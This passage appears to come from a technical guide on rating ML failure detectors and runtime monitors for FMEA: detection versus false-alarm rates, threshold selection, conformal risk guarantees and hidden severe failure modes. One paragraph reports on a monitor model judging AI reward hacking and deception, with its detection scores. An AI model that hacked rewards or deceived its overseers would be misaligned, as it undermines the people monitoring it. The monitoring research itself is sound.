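Guerin and colleagues first tested two monitors on a small CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 79% of the original test images. They also changed the brightness of the 10,000 test images. Each monitor learned what features of the training images normally look like and rejected images with unusual ones. One took the features from the classifier, and the other took them from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct images. Both had thresholds that rejected 30% of the training data.

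Scored on the classifier's errors, the autoencoder monitor had an SG of 0.184, an RH of 0.140 and an AC of 0.304, which convert to a detection rate of 57% and a false alarm rate of 45%. The other monitor had values of 0.074, 0.251 and 0.154, which give 22.8% for both rates. Random alarms on 22.8% of the images would have done equally well. This monitor's AC was much lower only because it raised fewer alarms.

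The other two experiments compare error labels with the result for the whole system. In the driving experiment, a simulated car used an object detector to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor raised an alarm when image contrast was too low or the predicted boxes changed implausibly between frames, and any alarm stopped the car. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations of 220 frames with 12 types of image disturbance, such as smoke, rain and sun flare.

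In the drone experiment, a network looked for a safe emergency landing zone in aerial photographs. The monitor examined each candidate zone again at full resolution and rejected it if it contained any road or building. If no candidate was left, the drone would stop its motors and open a parachute where it was. The test used 70 photographs and five altered versions of each, 420 images in total.

| Experiment | What the scoring counts | SG | RH | AC | SG / (SG + RH) |
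|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian avoidance | Wrong outputs | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% |
| Pedestrian avoidance | Accidents and running time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |
| Drone landing | Unsafe candidate zones | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not applicable | 81% |
| Drone landing | Safety of the zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not applicable | 34% |

Measured against error labels, the pedestrian monitor is very similar to the running example, with a detection rate of 76% and a false alarm rate of 0.065 / 0.753 = 8.6%. But in the simulation it prevented only half of the accidents. Accidents occurred in 15% of the runs, or about eight, so the 50% is based on about four prevented accidents and is very uncertain. The simulated car could also stop instantly, which a real car can't do.

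The Availability Cost rose from 0.065 to 0.800 because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. At a false alarm rate of 8.6%, if errors were independent between frames, the first false alarm would come after about 12 of the 220 frames on average. A car that could drive on after a short stop would lose less time, so the 0.800 depends on the response to an alarm as well as on the monitor. The team needs to know that response before it can say how much a given false alarm rate reduces availability.

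Drone landing has no Availability Cost, because a drone making an emergency landing has no mission left to complete. Its safety results differ mainly because the scoring of candidates ignores false alarms. When the monitor rejects a good zone, there may be no other good one, and the drone may land somewhere worse than it would have without a monitor. When that happens, the Safety Gain for that image is negative.

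### Runway detection

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied the metrics to a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were absent from its training data. They counted the network as wrong on 20.2% of the images, where it missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or reported a runway where there was none.

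They combined three monitors. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach. Another checked whether the brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges in the image were within the usual range of the training data. The last looked for unusual values inside the network. Since the scoring uses error labels, the results convert directly:

| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
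|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22.8% | 19.9% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| Values inside the network | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 19.8% | 8.3% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48.0% | 39.0% |

Together, the monitors reject about half of the wrong outputs at an Availability Cost of about 0.3, measured as a share of all images. The false alarm rate, measured as a share of the images with correct outputs, is 39%.

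Of the combined monitors' alarms, 0.097 / 0.408 = 23.8% are true, almost the same share as in the running example. But random alarms would be true 20.2% of the time here and only 2% of the time in the running example, so the combined monitors are weak even though the running example's detector is fairly good. The two monitors that ignore the network's output are barely better than chance at finding its errors.

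The position monitor is supposed to reject images from outside the permitted approach, whether or not the network is right about them. The metric counts every such rejection of a correct output as a false alarm, although the aircraft should not rely on the network there anyway. This is a reason to judge the monitor more leniently, but Dario and colleagues still conclude that the availability is too low for safety-critical use.

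Dario and colleagues also tested the monitors on images with added blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness. At the lowest noise level, the image-property monitor had an SG of 0.319, an RH of 0 and an AC of 0.679. Its detection rate was 100%, which would earn D = 1 on the intensive care scale, but it rejected practically every image. At the highest noise level, it rejected all of them, but the AC fell to 0.184 because the network was right on only 18.4% of those images, and AC cannot exceed the share of correct outputs. A falling Availability Cost can therefore mean that the network is getting worse. The researchers consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such images because the images are rare in practice, but a team would need to confirm that for its own camera.

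### Few false alarms and no detections

The opposite problem appears in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025). Their monitor learns readable rules that relate weather, road type, time of day and image quality to an object detector's errors. They compared it with standard classifiers and random alarms, using the 87% of 2,626 road images that were taken in conditions where the detector was supposed to be reliable.

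When every missed object counted as an error, the rule-based monitor had an SG of 0.0175, an RH of 0.3968 and an AC of 0.0145. This corresponds to a detection rate of about 4% and a false alarm rate of about 2.5%. They then counted only misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead:

| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 | 40% | 43% |
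| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 | 85% | 77% |
| Rule-based | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 | 0% | 3% |

The detection rates are rough. SG + RH describes the object detector without a monitor, so it should be the same in every row, but it varies from 0.0038 to 0.0057. Those values correspond to about 9 and 13 hazardous images, so one image more or less changes a detection rate by 8 to 11 percentage points.

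Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor can improve safety without reducing availability. The table shows a low Availability Cost but doesn't support the claim about safety. The SG of zero means the monitor caught none of the hazardous misses, so the RH of 0.0050 would be the same without it. They attribute the low gain to the conditions, in which the object detector was already reliable and left little to improve. The detector's reliability may explain why the hazard is small, but it doesn't justify lowering D, which would be 10 on the intensive care scale.

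### False alarms as failure modes

In many products, a false alarm costs time or comfort and nothing worse. It becomes a safety matter when the response carries its own risk, as emergency braking on a motorway does, or when the rejected output was the only safe option, as with the drone's last landing zone. The row for the wrong output cannot represent this, because its effect column describes what happens when the failure passes unnoticed. The false alarm then needs its own row:

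| | Row for the wrong output | Row for the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Classifier labels a pedestrian as a roadside object | Failure detector rejects a correct label |
| Effect | Vehicle brakes too late | Vehicle brakes hard on a clear road and the car behind hits it |
| Occurrence | Error rate for this failure mode | False alarms per output or per hour |
| Detection | Failure detector | Any check that stops the braking, such as a radar that confirms the road is clear |

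In the running example, 4,900 of 100,000 outputs are false alarms, or 49,000 per million. On the Mississippi State University scale this gives O = 7, the same rating the wrong outputs would get if they all belonged to one failure mode. The 75.2% detection rate does not apply to the new row, because a failure detector cannot catch its own false alarms. If the system acts on every alarm and nothing checks it first, D is 10.

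When the worksheet includes both rows, lowering the threshold improves D in one and worsens O in the other. Choosing the operating point involves weighing these two effects. If the worksheet had only the first row, every additional alarm would look like an improvement.

### Spurious trips in industrial safety systems

The process industry has dealt with the same problem for decades. A safety instrumented function is an automatic protection, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a pipeline gets too high. Engineers call it a spurious trip when the function acts without need. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, distinguish between spurious operation of a single element, a spurious trip of the whole function, and a shutdown of the process. The same distinction is useful for a failure detector, because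 a false alarm in one frame need not lead to braking.

IEC 61508 classifies spurious activations as safe failures because they normally bring the equipment into a safe state. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* describes them as a possible side effect of fail-safe design. They can still cause harm, and Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, list lost production, stress on components and the risk of a hazardous event during the restart. Some spurious activations are dangerous immediately, such as an airbag that inflates while the car is moving. The slides also include false demands, the closest equivalent to a false alarm from a failure detector, where the system reacts to something that only looks like a hazard, such as a reflection of the sun detected as a fire.

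Spurious trips can also reduce detection. Ye (2020) warns in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that operators lose trust in a function that trips too often and may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. If drivers in the running example kept the detector off 30% of the time, it would catch only 0.7 × 75.2% = 52.6% of the failures, and D on the intensive care scale would rise from 3 to 5.

Ye treats the prevention of spurious trips as a separate function with its own reliability model. For example, when two valves are in series on a pipeline, either can stop the flow, so a spurious trip occurs if either closes by mistake. Adding the second valve therefore makes the protection more reliable but doubles the spurious trip rate.

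Engineers can reduce the rate by requiring agreement between several sensors, much as a persistence filter requires agreement between several frames. For a system that trips when two of three sensors call for it, Ye gives

spurious trip rate = 6(1 − β)²λ²T + βλ,

where λ is the rate for one sensor, T is the mean time to repair it and β is the share of its spurious failures that affect all the sensors at once. Suppose that λ is 10 per million hours and T is 24 hours. If the sensors were fully independent (β = 0), the rate would be 0.014 per million hours, about 700 times lower than for a single sensor. With β = 10%, it is 1.01 per million hours, only about 10 times lower, and nearly all of it comes from the term for common causes. Correlated video frames weaken a persistence filter in the same way.

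According to Ye, IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, requires a maximum allowable spurious trip rate for every safety instrumented function. A similar limit for a failure detector would be the number of false alarms per hour that the product can tolerate, specified alongside the detection rate it needs. If the limit were one false alarm in 100 hours, the detector in the running example could raise at most one in 3.6 million decisions. The 100,000 inputs in its test are far too few to confirm that rate.

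## Choosing the operating point

With a limit of one false alarm in 100 hours, the detector in the running example would be almost useless. On the equal-variance curve with an AUROC of 0.95, it would catch about 0.4% of failures, so D would be 10 on the intensive care scale. The curve is only a rough guide that far out, but the rating clearly depends on how the team chooses the threshold. The table applies four common rules to this curve, with D again from the intensive care scale:

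| Rule | Setting in the example | Detection rate | False alarm rate | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting convention | 95% recall | 95% | 24.8% | 1 |
| Minimum expected cost | A miss costs as much as 49 false alarms | 87.8% | 12.2% | 2 |
| Required detection rate | At least 85% | 85% | 9.9% | 2 |
| False alarm budget | At most 5% | 75.2% | 5.0% | 3 |

### Reporting conventions

Researchers fix the recall at 95% to make results comparable, not because a product needs that rate. Other conventions lead to other ratings. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, proposed seven metrics for supervisors, their name for runtime detectors that flag inputs unlike the training data. They tested one on 10,000 ordinary images from CIFAR-10 and 10,000 outliers from Tiny ImageNet, another collection of small photographs. Three of the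 metrics give an operating point for this detector:

| Convention | Outliers detected | Ordinary images rejected | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false positive rate | 28.4% | 5% | 8 |
| 95% recall | 95% | 57.5% | 1 |
| 95% false positive rate | 99.8% | 95% | 1 |

The 57.5% is calculated from the reported precision of 62.3% at 95% recall. All these rates are for outliers, so they could only support a rating for an FMEA row about unfamiliar inputs.

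*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2021) argues that the application should determine which metric matters. It suggests that missing few outliers at a 95% false positive rate would probably matter more than a high AUROC in a safety-critical application. But a product that rejects 95% of ordinary images is practically unusable, so a detection rate measured at that operating point cannot support an FMEA detection rating.

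### Required detection rates and false alarm budgets

A required detection rate should come from the safety goal. If the vehicle can tolerate at most 300 undetected failures per 100,000 outputs and the classifier makes 2,000 errors in those outputs, the detector has to catch at least 1 − 300/2,000 = 85% of them. The team then uses the highest threshold that reaches 85%, since a lower one would add unnecessary false alarms. This rule fixes the rating in advance but not the false alarm rate, so the team still has to check whether the product can tolerate a false alarm rate of 9.9%.

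Deriving the requirement can be harder than applying it. In Ferreira and colleagues' example, a mobile robot must not collide with a human. Engineers can turn this into a comparison between the braking distance and the distance to any obstacle a laser senses. A camera network that has to distinguish pedestrians from vehicles has no equally simple check.

With a false alarm budget, the team sets the highest false alarm rate it can accept and takes the best detection rate available within that limit. Provost and Fawcett call this the Neyman-Pearson criterion in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. They point out that the best classifier can change with the limit, as it does for the two normal models whose ROC curves cross at a false alarm rate of 16.5%.

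The budget can also limit the total number of alarms. Provost and Fawcett consider a workforce that can process a fixed number of cases, such as remote operators who check every alarm. If they could check about 3,070 of every 100,000 outputs, the detector in the example would catch 60% of failures. If the classifier's failures then doubled to 4,000, true alarms would take up more of the operators' time. The team would have to raise the threshold to stay within the limit, and the detection rate would fall to 51%.

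### Minimum expected cost

The cost rule balances the two kinds of mistake. For a classifier with error rate e, the expected cost per output is

e × (1 − detection rate) × cost of a miss + (1 − e) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose the team lowers the threshold slightly, so that the detection rate rises by Δd and the false alarm rate by Δf. This saves e × Δd × cost of a miss and adds (1 − e) × Δf × cost of a false alarm. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile until the two amounts are equal, and at that point

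slope of the ROC curve = Δd/Δf = ((1 − e)/e) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Provost and Fawcett derive the same slope geometrically. All operating points with equal expected cost lie on a straight line with this slope, and lines nearer the top left corner of the plot have lower expected costs. The optimal operating point is where the lowest-cost line that still reaches the ROC curve touches it.

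In the running example, (1 − e)/e is 49. If a miss is as bad as 49 false alarms, the slope is 1, and the optimum is 87.8% detection with 12.2% false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the slope is 0.049, and the optimum moves to 99.3% detection with 55.3% false alarms. The second threshold catches about 230 more of the 2,000 failures and raises about 42,000 more false alarms. That is about 180 false alarms for each extra failure caught, well below the 1,000 that would be as bad as a miss.

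The optimum also depends on e. Each cell in the next table gives the detection rate followed by the false alarm rate:

| Error rate e | A miss costs 49 false alarms | A miss costs 1,000 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 71.2%, 3.9% | 96.8%, 32.0% |
| 1% | 80.5%, 7.1% | 98.5%, 43.3% |
| 2% | 87.8%, 12.2% | 99.3%, 55.3% |
| 4% | 92.9%, 19.6% | 99.7%, 67.0% |

In the middle column, D ranges from 3 to 1 although the detector and the costs are the same. A team can easily misjudge the error rate e if it deliberately collects difficult scenes to get enough failures for the test. If 20% of the test outputs were wrong and the team put that figure into the rule, it would choose 98.7% detection and 46.6% false alarms. At the true error rate of 2%, the total cost of that choice would be almost twice the minimum.

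Costs are uncertain too. Provost and Fawcett suggest using a range of costs and checking how much the optimum changes. In one of their examples, a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss costs $200 to $250. With these costs and the 2% error rate, the best detection rate for the running example could range from 68% to 81%, and D from 4 to 2.

Any threshold, however it is chosen, implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. This is the reply to a more basic objection, that nobody can sensibly weigh an injury against lost service. The running example's threshold is optimal only if a miss is 16 times as bad as a false alarm, and 95% recall is optimal only if a miss is 150 times as bad. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) prefer to set a target risk because meaningful weights are hard to determine in many applications, and they mention disengaging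 an autopilot as an example.

This reply shows that a team cannot avoid the trade-off, but not how many unnecessary stops should count as equal to one missed pedestrian. It seems safer to derive the required detection rate from the safety goal, then calculate the number of stops it implies as a check. If that number is only 16, someone should have to justify it.

### Coverage breakpoints

Another way to choose a threshold is to require a certain accuracy among the accepted outputs. Henriksson and colleagues do this in their 2019 framework with two acceptance rates, which they call "coverage breakpoints". They count every output for an outlier as wrong, so adding outliers to the test lowers the network's accuracy. The coverage breakpoint at performance level (CBPL) is the acceptance rate at which the accepted outputs are as accurate as the network was without outliers. The coverage breakpoint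 at full anomaly detection (CBFAD) is the acceptance rate at which the detector has rejected every outlier.

A team can convert CBPL into an operating point if it knows the network's original accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 test, this was 91.9%, so the selective risk at the breakpoint is 8.1%. With the outliers included, 10,810 of the 20,000 outputs are wrong, and e is 54.05%. The reported CBPL is 22.64%, which gives

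detection rate = 1 − (0.081 × 0.2264) / 0.5405 = 96.6%

and a false alarm rate of 54.7%. To restore the original accuracy, the detector has to reject more than half of the correct outputs.

The CBFAD in this test is zero, because no useful threshold removes all the outliers. Henriksson and colleagues also tested a detector on simulated motorway images, with fog or city streets as the outliers. It separated both kinds of outlier from the ordinary images perfectly, yet the CBFAD was 50% for fog and 62% for city streets. The two values differ only because the 788 ordinary images were mixed with 787 foggy images in one test set and 488 city images in the other. If fog affected one image in 100, the same detector would have a CBFAD of 99%.

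CBPL also sets a stricter target for a more accurate network. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds the acceptance rate at a fixed error rate of 10%. This makes networks easier to compare, but a product would still need its own error limit.

The conversion can also show that a published value is wrong. The 2021 study gives a CBPL of 50.4% for a network with 86.1% accuracy. To reach that CBPL on 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 outliers, the detector would have to accept 8,685 correct outputs, but the network produced only 8,611.

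### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that meets a target in one test may miss it in the next. Geifman and El-Yaniv propose an algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, that allows for this. It needs a trained classifier, a confidence score, m labelled outputs, a target for the selective risk and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. It then searches for a threshold as follows:

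1. Sort the outputs by confidence.
2. Take the output in the middle of the current search range and use its confidence as a trial threshold.
3. Count the errors among the accepted outputs and calculate an upper limit b on the true selective risk.
4. If b is below the target, continue with the thresholds that accept more outputs. Otherwise, continue with those that accept fewer.
5. After k steps, where k is log₂ m rounded up, return the last threshold and its limit b.

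If x of the N accepted outputs are wrong, b is the solution of

Σ C(N, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᴺ⁻ʲ = δ/k, summed over j from 0 to x.

The left side is the probability of x or fewer errors if the true risk were b. Dividing δ by k accounts for the k thresholds that the algorithm tries on the same data. With 5,000 outputs, k is 13.

The true selective risk is at most b with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any confidence score, provided the labelled outputs are independent samples from the same distribution as the outputs in service. If the score ranks errors badly, b may be far from the target.

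Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm with δ = 0.001 on a CIFAR-10 network with 93.54% accuracy. They used about 5,000 images to select thresholds and another 5,000 or so to test them. The test results convert as follows, assuming an error rate of 6.46% in the test half as well:

| Target risk | Risk in the test | Acceptance rate | Detection rate | False alarm rate | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
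| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% | 88.8% | 16.8% | 2 |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% | 80.5% | 10.8% | 2 |
| 3% | 2.61% | 89.7% | 63.8% | 6.6% | 4 |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 8 |

All four thresholds meet their targets, but the last one detects only about a quarter of the errors. The detection rating (D) therefore has to come from the conversion rather than the guarantee.

A later method can limit the share of missed failures directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a loss between 0 and B that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. For a failure detector, the team can use wrong outputs only and set the loss to 1 for a miss and 0 for an alarm, so B = 1. Lowering the threshold can never add a miss, so the condition holds. With n failures and a target miss rate α, the method takes the highest threshold for which

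(number of misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next failure as a miss. With 2,000 failures and α = 10%, the detector may miss at most 199 of them at the chosen threshold. With eight failures, even zero misses would give 1/9, or 11%, which is above the 10% limit, so the system would have to raise an alarm on every output.

The method guarantees that the probability of missing the next failure is at most α if the failures are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the selection data and the new failure would not change their joint distribution. Independent samples from one distribution meet this condition. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this probability is an average over both the selection data and the new failure. A particular threshold can therefore miss more than a fraction α of future failures.

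The measured miss rate often exceeds the chosen limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit the share of polyp pixels that a medical imaging network missed to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, although some of the variation between splits comes from the limited number of test images.

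A team that deploys one threshold may want a guarantee for that threshold. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) calculates the probability that a threshold exceeds a limit α on one class's error rate, and keeps this probability below δ. With failures as that class, α = 10% and δ = 5%, the threshold may miss only 177 of the 2,000 failures instead of 199. The calculation requires independent failures and, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes, a minimum sample size. Here the minimum is 29 failures, because a detector with a true miss rate of 10% would still catch 28 in a row slightly more than 5% of the time.

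Conformal risk control does not work for selective risk in its original form. Raising more alarms can increase selective risk if they mostly remove correct outputs, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can then fail by almost any amount. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, adds a correction based on how far the threshold moves when one output is left out of the data. If K is the largest such move, counted in places in the sorted list, the selective risk is at most

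α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1),

where E[K] is the average of K, which the team can estimate by resampling. With n = 5,000, α = 1% and an average K of 5, the correction is 0.2 percentage points.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead bounds the excess risk for a fixed list of m candidate thresholds. The bound is on the order of √(log(m)/n). For 100 thresholds and 5,000 outputs, this is about 3 percentage points, which is too large for a target of 1%.

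None of these guarantees covers a change in conditions after the team selects the threshold, so more night driving, as in the earlier example, could still lower the detection rate. Neighbouring video frames also violate the independence assumption. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that are not exchangeable, but the team still has to know how the selection data differ from the conditions in service.

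### Restating the rating after a change

A rating applies to one threshold. Suppose drivers complain about unnecessary braking, and the manufacturer raises the threshold until the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 2%. The detection rate drops from 75.2% to 61%, and D rises from 3 to 4. In a row with S = 9 and O = 4, the risk priority number goes from 108 to 144. The worksheet should therefore record the threshold next to the rating, so that anyone who changes the threshold knows to revise the rating.

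If the scores change, the same threshold may no longer give the same detection rating (D). For example, retraining might make the classifier more confident and lower every suspicion score by half a standard deviation of the correct outputs' scores. The ROC curve and the AUROC would stay the same, but the old threshold would now catch 57% of failures instead of 75.2%, so D would be 5.

Real networks can change less predictably than this. Henriksson and colleagues saved each network after every ten passes through the training data and tested the detectors on every version. Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the AUROC for outliers varied by up to 10 points on one data set and 20 on another. Unchanged accuracy therefore does not show that an old rating still holds. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a model, prompt, policy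 or workflow and retesting the affected parts, because evidence from the previous configuration may no longer be valid.

### Separate data for selection and rating

If a team chooses a threshold because it did well on certain data, the results on those data will tend to overstate how well it does on new data. In a test of a CIFAR-100 network with a target risk of 2%, Geifman and El-Yaniv measured a selective risk of 1.19% on the half of the data they had used to choose the threshold and 1.87% on the other half. The second figure was still below the algorithm's limit of 1.97%, but a detection rating based on the first would have been too optimistic.

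The bias is largest when there are few failures. Suppose a failure mode has 20 examples, and the team picks the highest threshold that catches 19 of them. The measured detection rate is 95%, but the expected miss rate on new failures is (1 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 9.5%, so the expected detection rate is 90.5%. With 2,000 failures, the gap between the measured and expected rates is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

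Comparing several detectors adds to the bias even if each has a fixed threshold. If ten detectors all truly catch 75% of failures and the team tests each on its own sample of 40, the highest score will average about 85%. On the intensive care scale, chance alone would improve D from 3 to 2.

A team that trains its own confidence score needs three separate sets of data to train the score, select the threshold, and measure the detection rate for the worksheet. It should use the third set only after it has fixed the threshold. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package for classes ranked by importance, uses separate subsets for the first two steps. For video, the team should assign each drive to a single set. Otherwise, nearly identical frames could end up in both the selection data and the measurement data.

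## Severe failure modes hidden by aggregate scores

A detection rate can be correct for the whole test and badly wrong for one row of the FMEA. Suppose that 1,900 of the 2,000 failures in the running example are mild, such as labelling a lamp post as a tree, and 100 are severe, such as labelling a pedestrian as a roadside object. At the same threshold, the detector catches far fewer of the severe ones:

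| | Failures | Detected | Missed | Detection rate | D (intensive care scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1,900 | 1,474 | 426 | 77.6% | 3 |
| Severe | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30.0% | 7 or 8 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,504 | 496 | 75.2% | 3 |

A rate of 30% is on the boundary between two levels, and the cautious choice is D = 8. If the severe row has S = 9 and O = 5, its risk priority number is 360. A team that used the total of 75.2% would enter D = 3 and get 135.

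The total is close to the rate for mild failures because severe failures are only 5% of all failures. In the worst case, every missed failure belongs to the same mode. If that mode makes up a share w of all failures, then

detection rate for the mode ≥ 1 − (1 − total detection rate) / w.

When severe failures make up 5% of the total (w = 5%), a detector with a total score of 95% could miss all of them, while one with a total score of 99% must catch at least 80% of them.

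### The same gap in AUROC and AURC

AUROC and AURC do not reveal the gap either, because they classify each output only as right or wrong. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* defines both this way, so a missed tumour and a trivial mistake with the same confidence would affect the result equally.

The AUROC for all failures is the average of the AUROCs for the individual modes, weighted by each mode's share of the failures:

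AUROC = w₁ × AUROC₁ + w₂ × AUROC₂ + …

If all scores are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, the detection rates in the table correspond to an AUROC of 0.955 for mild failures and 0.786 for severe ones. The combined AUROC is 0.95 × 0.955 + 0.05 × 0.786 = 0.947. If the detector caught 77.6% of severe failures, as it does mild ones, instead of 30%, the combined AUROC would be 0.955, an increase of less than 0.01.

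Detector B from the earlier comparison is a more extreme case. If the 100 failures it misses are the severe ones, it catches no severe failures, despite its AUROC of 0.95.

AURC changes more because it weights confident failures more heavily. Under the same assumptions it is about 0.0015, compared with 0.0012 if all failures were as easy to detect as the mild ones. But it would also be 0.0015 if the 100 hard-to-detect failures involved lamp posts and the failures involving pedestrians were among the easy ones.

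*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) shows a similar problem with excess-AURC, which counts missed malware and false alarms equally. DeepDrebin had the lowest excess-AURC of 16 combinations of classifier and confidence score. Yet rejecting its uncertain outputs lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 7.4 percentage points on the outputs that remained. In nine of the 16 combinations, rejection removed correct malware detections faster than errors.

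### Why severe failures may be harder to detect

Severe failures may involve objects or conditions that are rare in the training data. *Med-AR* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, describes rare diseases as harder to recognise and more prone to overconfident failure, but it presents this as motivation, not as a result. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), predictive uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. A detector based on that uncertainty would raise more alarms in these groups, so rarity alone does not determine whether the detection rate is high or low.

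There is better evidence that rarity harms the classifier. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), classifiers were trained on images in which an irrelevant feature nearly always appeared with a particular class. Their test accuracy was close to 0% in the worst of the rare groups that broke this pattern, but their training accuracy in the rare groups was often perfect because of overfitting. A detector trained on the classifier's mistakes on those training images would therefore have few or no examples of the failures that matter most.

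Another explanation is that the classifier is confident in its worst mistakes. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) examines three types of error by a network that marks blood vessels in eye images. Comparing the network's outputs for rotated and flipped copies of an image reveals most errors at vessel edges and many missed thin vessels. Neither this method nor repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off reliably catches reflections and other bright spots that the network marks as vessels. The paper calls these errors the most dangerous because the network tends to be confident in them. It therefore shows that detection varies by type of error, but not that errors with worse clinical consequences are harder to detect.

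*Just Ask Jev* (2026) measures how much detection can vary by failure type. Jev is a model that judges whether another AI system has misbehaved, and its confidence should be lower when its judgement is wrong. The AUROC for using that confidence to separate right judgements from wrong ones was 0.878 for reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how it is scored, and 0.807 for deception. It was only 0.355 for social bias, where the most confident 10% of judgements were all wrong. The cause seems to have been a general question that did not describe what the social bias label meant, rather than the rarity or severity of the failure.

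A detector can also miss the same errors as the network it monitors. *IMPACT-Seg* (Hémon, Boussot and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that outlines 126 anatomical structures in medical scans. If the network misses a structure completely, there is no outline and so no uncertainty value. The detector never flags the omission, and the AUROC for failure detection does not count it. Missing an entire organ could be more serious than drawing its edge slightly wrong, which the detector can flag.

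The training data can also give the detector and the classifier a shared blind spot. Many detectors learn what normal inputs look like from the classifier's training set, including any images that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues argue that this teaches the detector to accept those mistakes, and they found that removing the misclassified images before training improved the detector.

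None of these studies compares detection rates for mild and severe failures. The closest is Salvi and colleagues' study of a rule-based monitor, which detected about 4% of all errors and none of the roughly 11 that could have led to a collision. But a monitor that detects 4% of errors regardless of severity would miss all 11 about 64% of the time, so the result does not show that hazardous errors were harder to detect. A team should therefore measure the detection rate for each severe failure mode rather than assume that it is lower than the overall rate or equal to it.

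### The same error in different situations

Guerin and colleagues use road signs to explain why classification errors should not all count equally. Reading a stop sign as "speed limit 30" is more serious than reading "speed limit 30" as "speed limit 20", because the first error may send the vehicle into crossing traffic, while the second makes it go more slowly than necessary.

A table giving a severity for each pair of true and predicted labels would capture this difference, but severity also depends on the situation. The misread stop sign may have no effect if the car ahead has already stopped, and driving at 20 can be dangerous if a lorry is close behind. Guerin and colleagues similarly point out that a vehicle can often fail to detect a pedestrian on the pavement without causing a hazard.

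If the team rates the whole row for its worst plausible effect, the row's detection rate might still come mostly from harmless cases. For example, suppose 90 of 100 misread stop signs are at empty crossings and 10 are at busy ones. If the detector catches 85 of the 90 and only 1 of the 10, the row's detection rate is 86%. On the intensive care scale this gives D = 2, although the detector misses 9 of the 10 dangerous cases.

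To split such a row, the team needs test records that include the vehicle's speed, its distance from the object and the surrounding traffic, as well as the true and predicted labels. The team may not be able to reconstruct these driving conditions from a single image later.

### Studies of subgroups

Most evidence on uneven detection comes from studies that divide inputs by group rather than by severity. Jones and colleagues (2021) showed that selective classification, which rejects uncertain outputs, can magnify differences in accuracy between groups. It may raise average accuracy while making the accepted outputs of one group less accurate. When the classifier was about equally accurate in every group before rejection, rejection improved accuracy in all of them.

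A detector lowers the accuracy of a group's accepted outputs when its false alarm rate in that group is higher than its detection rate. Suppose a group has 100 wrong and 900 correct outputs, and the detector rejects 4 of the wrong ones and 90 of the correct ones. Of the 906 accepted outputs, 96 are wrong, so the error rate rises from 10% to 10.6%.

In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) studied this problem in three vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. One of their data sets, Waterbirds, shows land and water birds against land or water backgrounds, which gives four groups. They used 1,199 images, without the group labels, to choose a threshold meant to accept 80% of outputs, then tested it on 5,794 other images.

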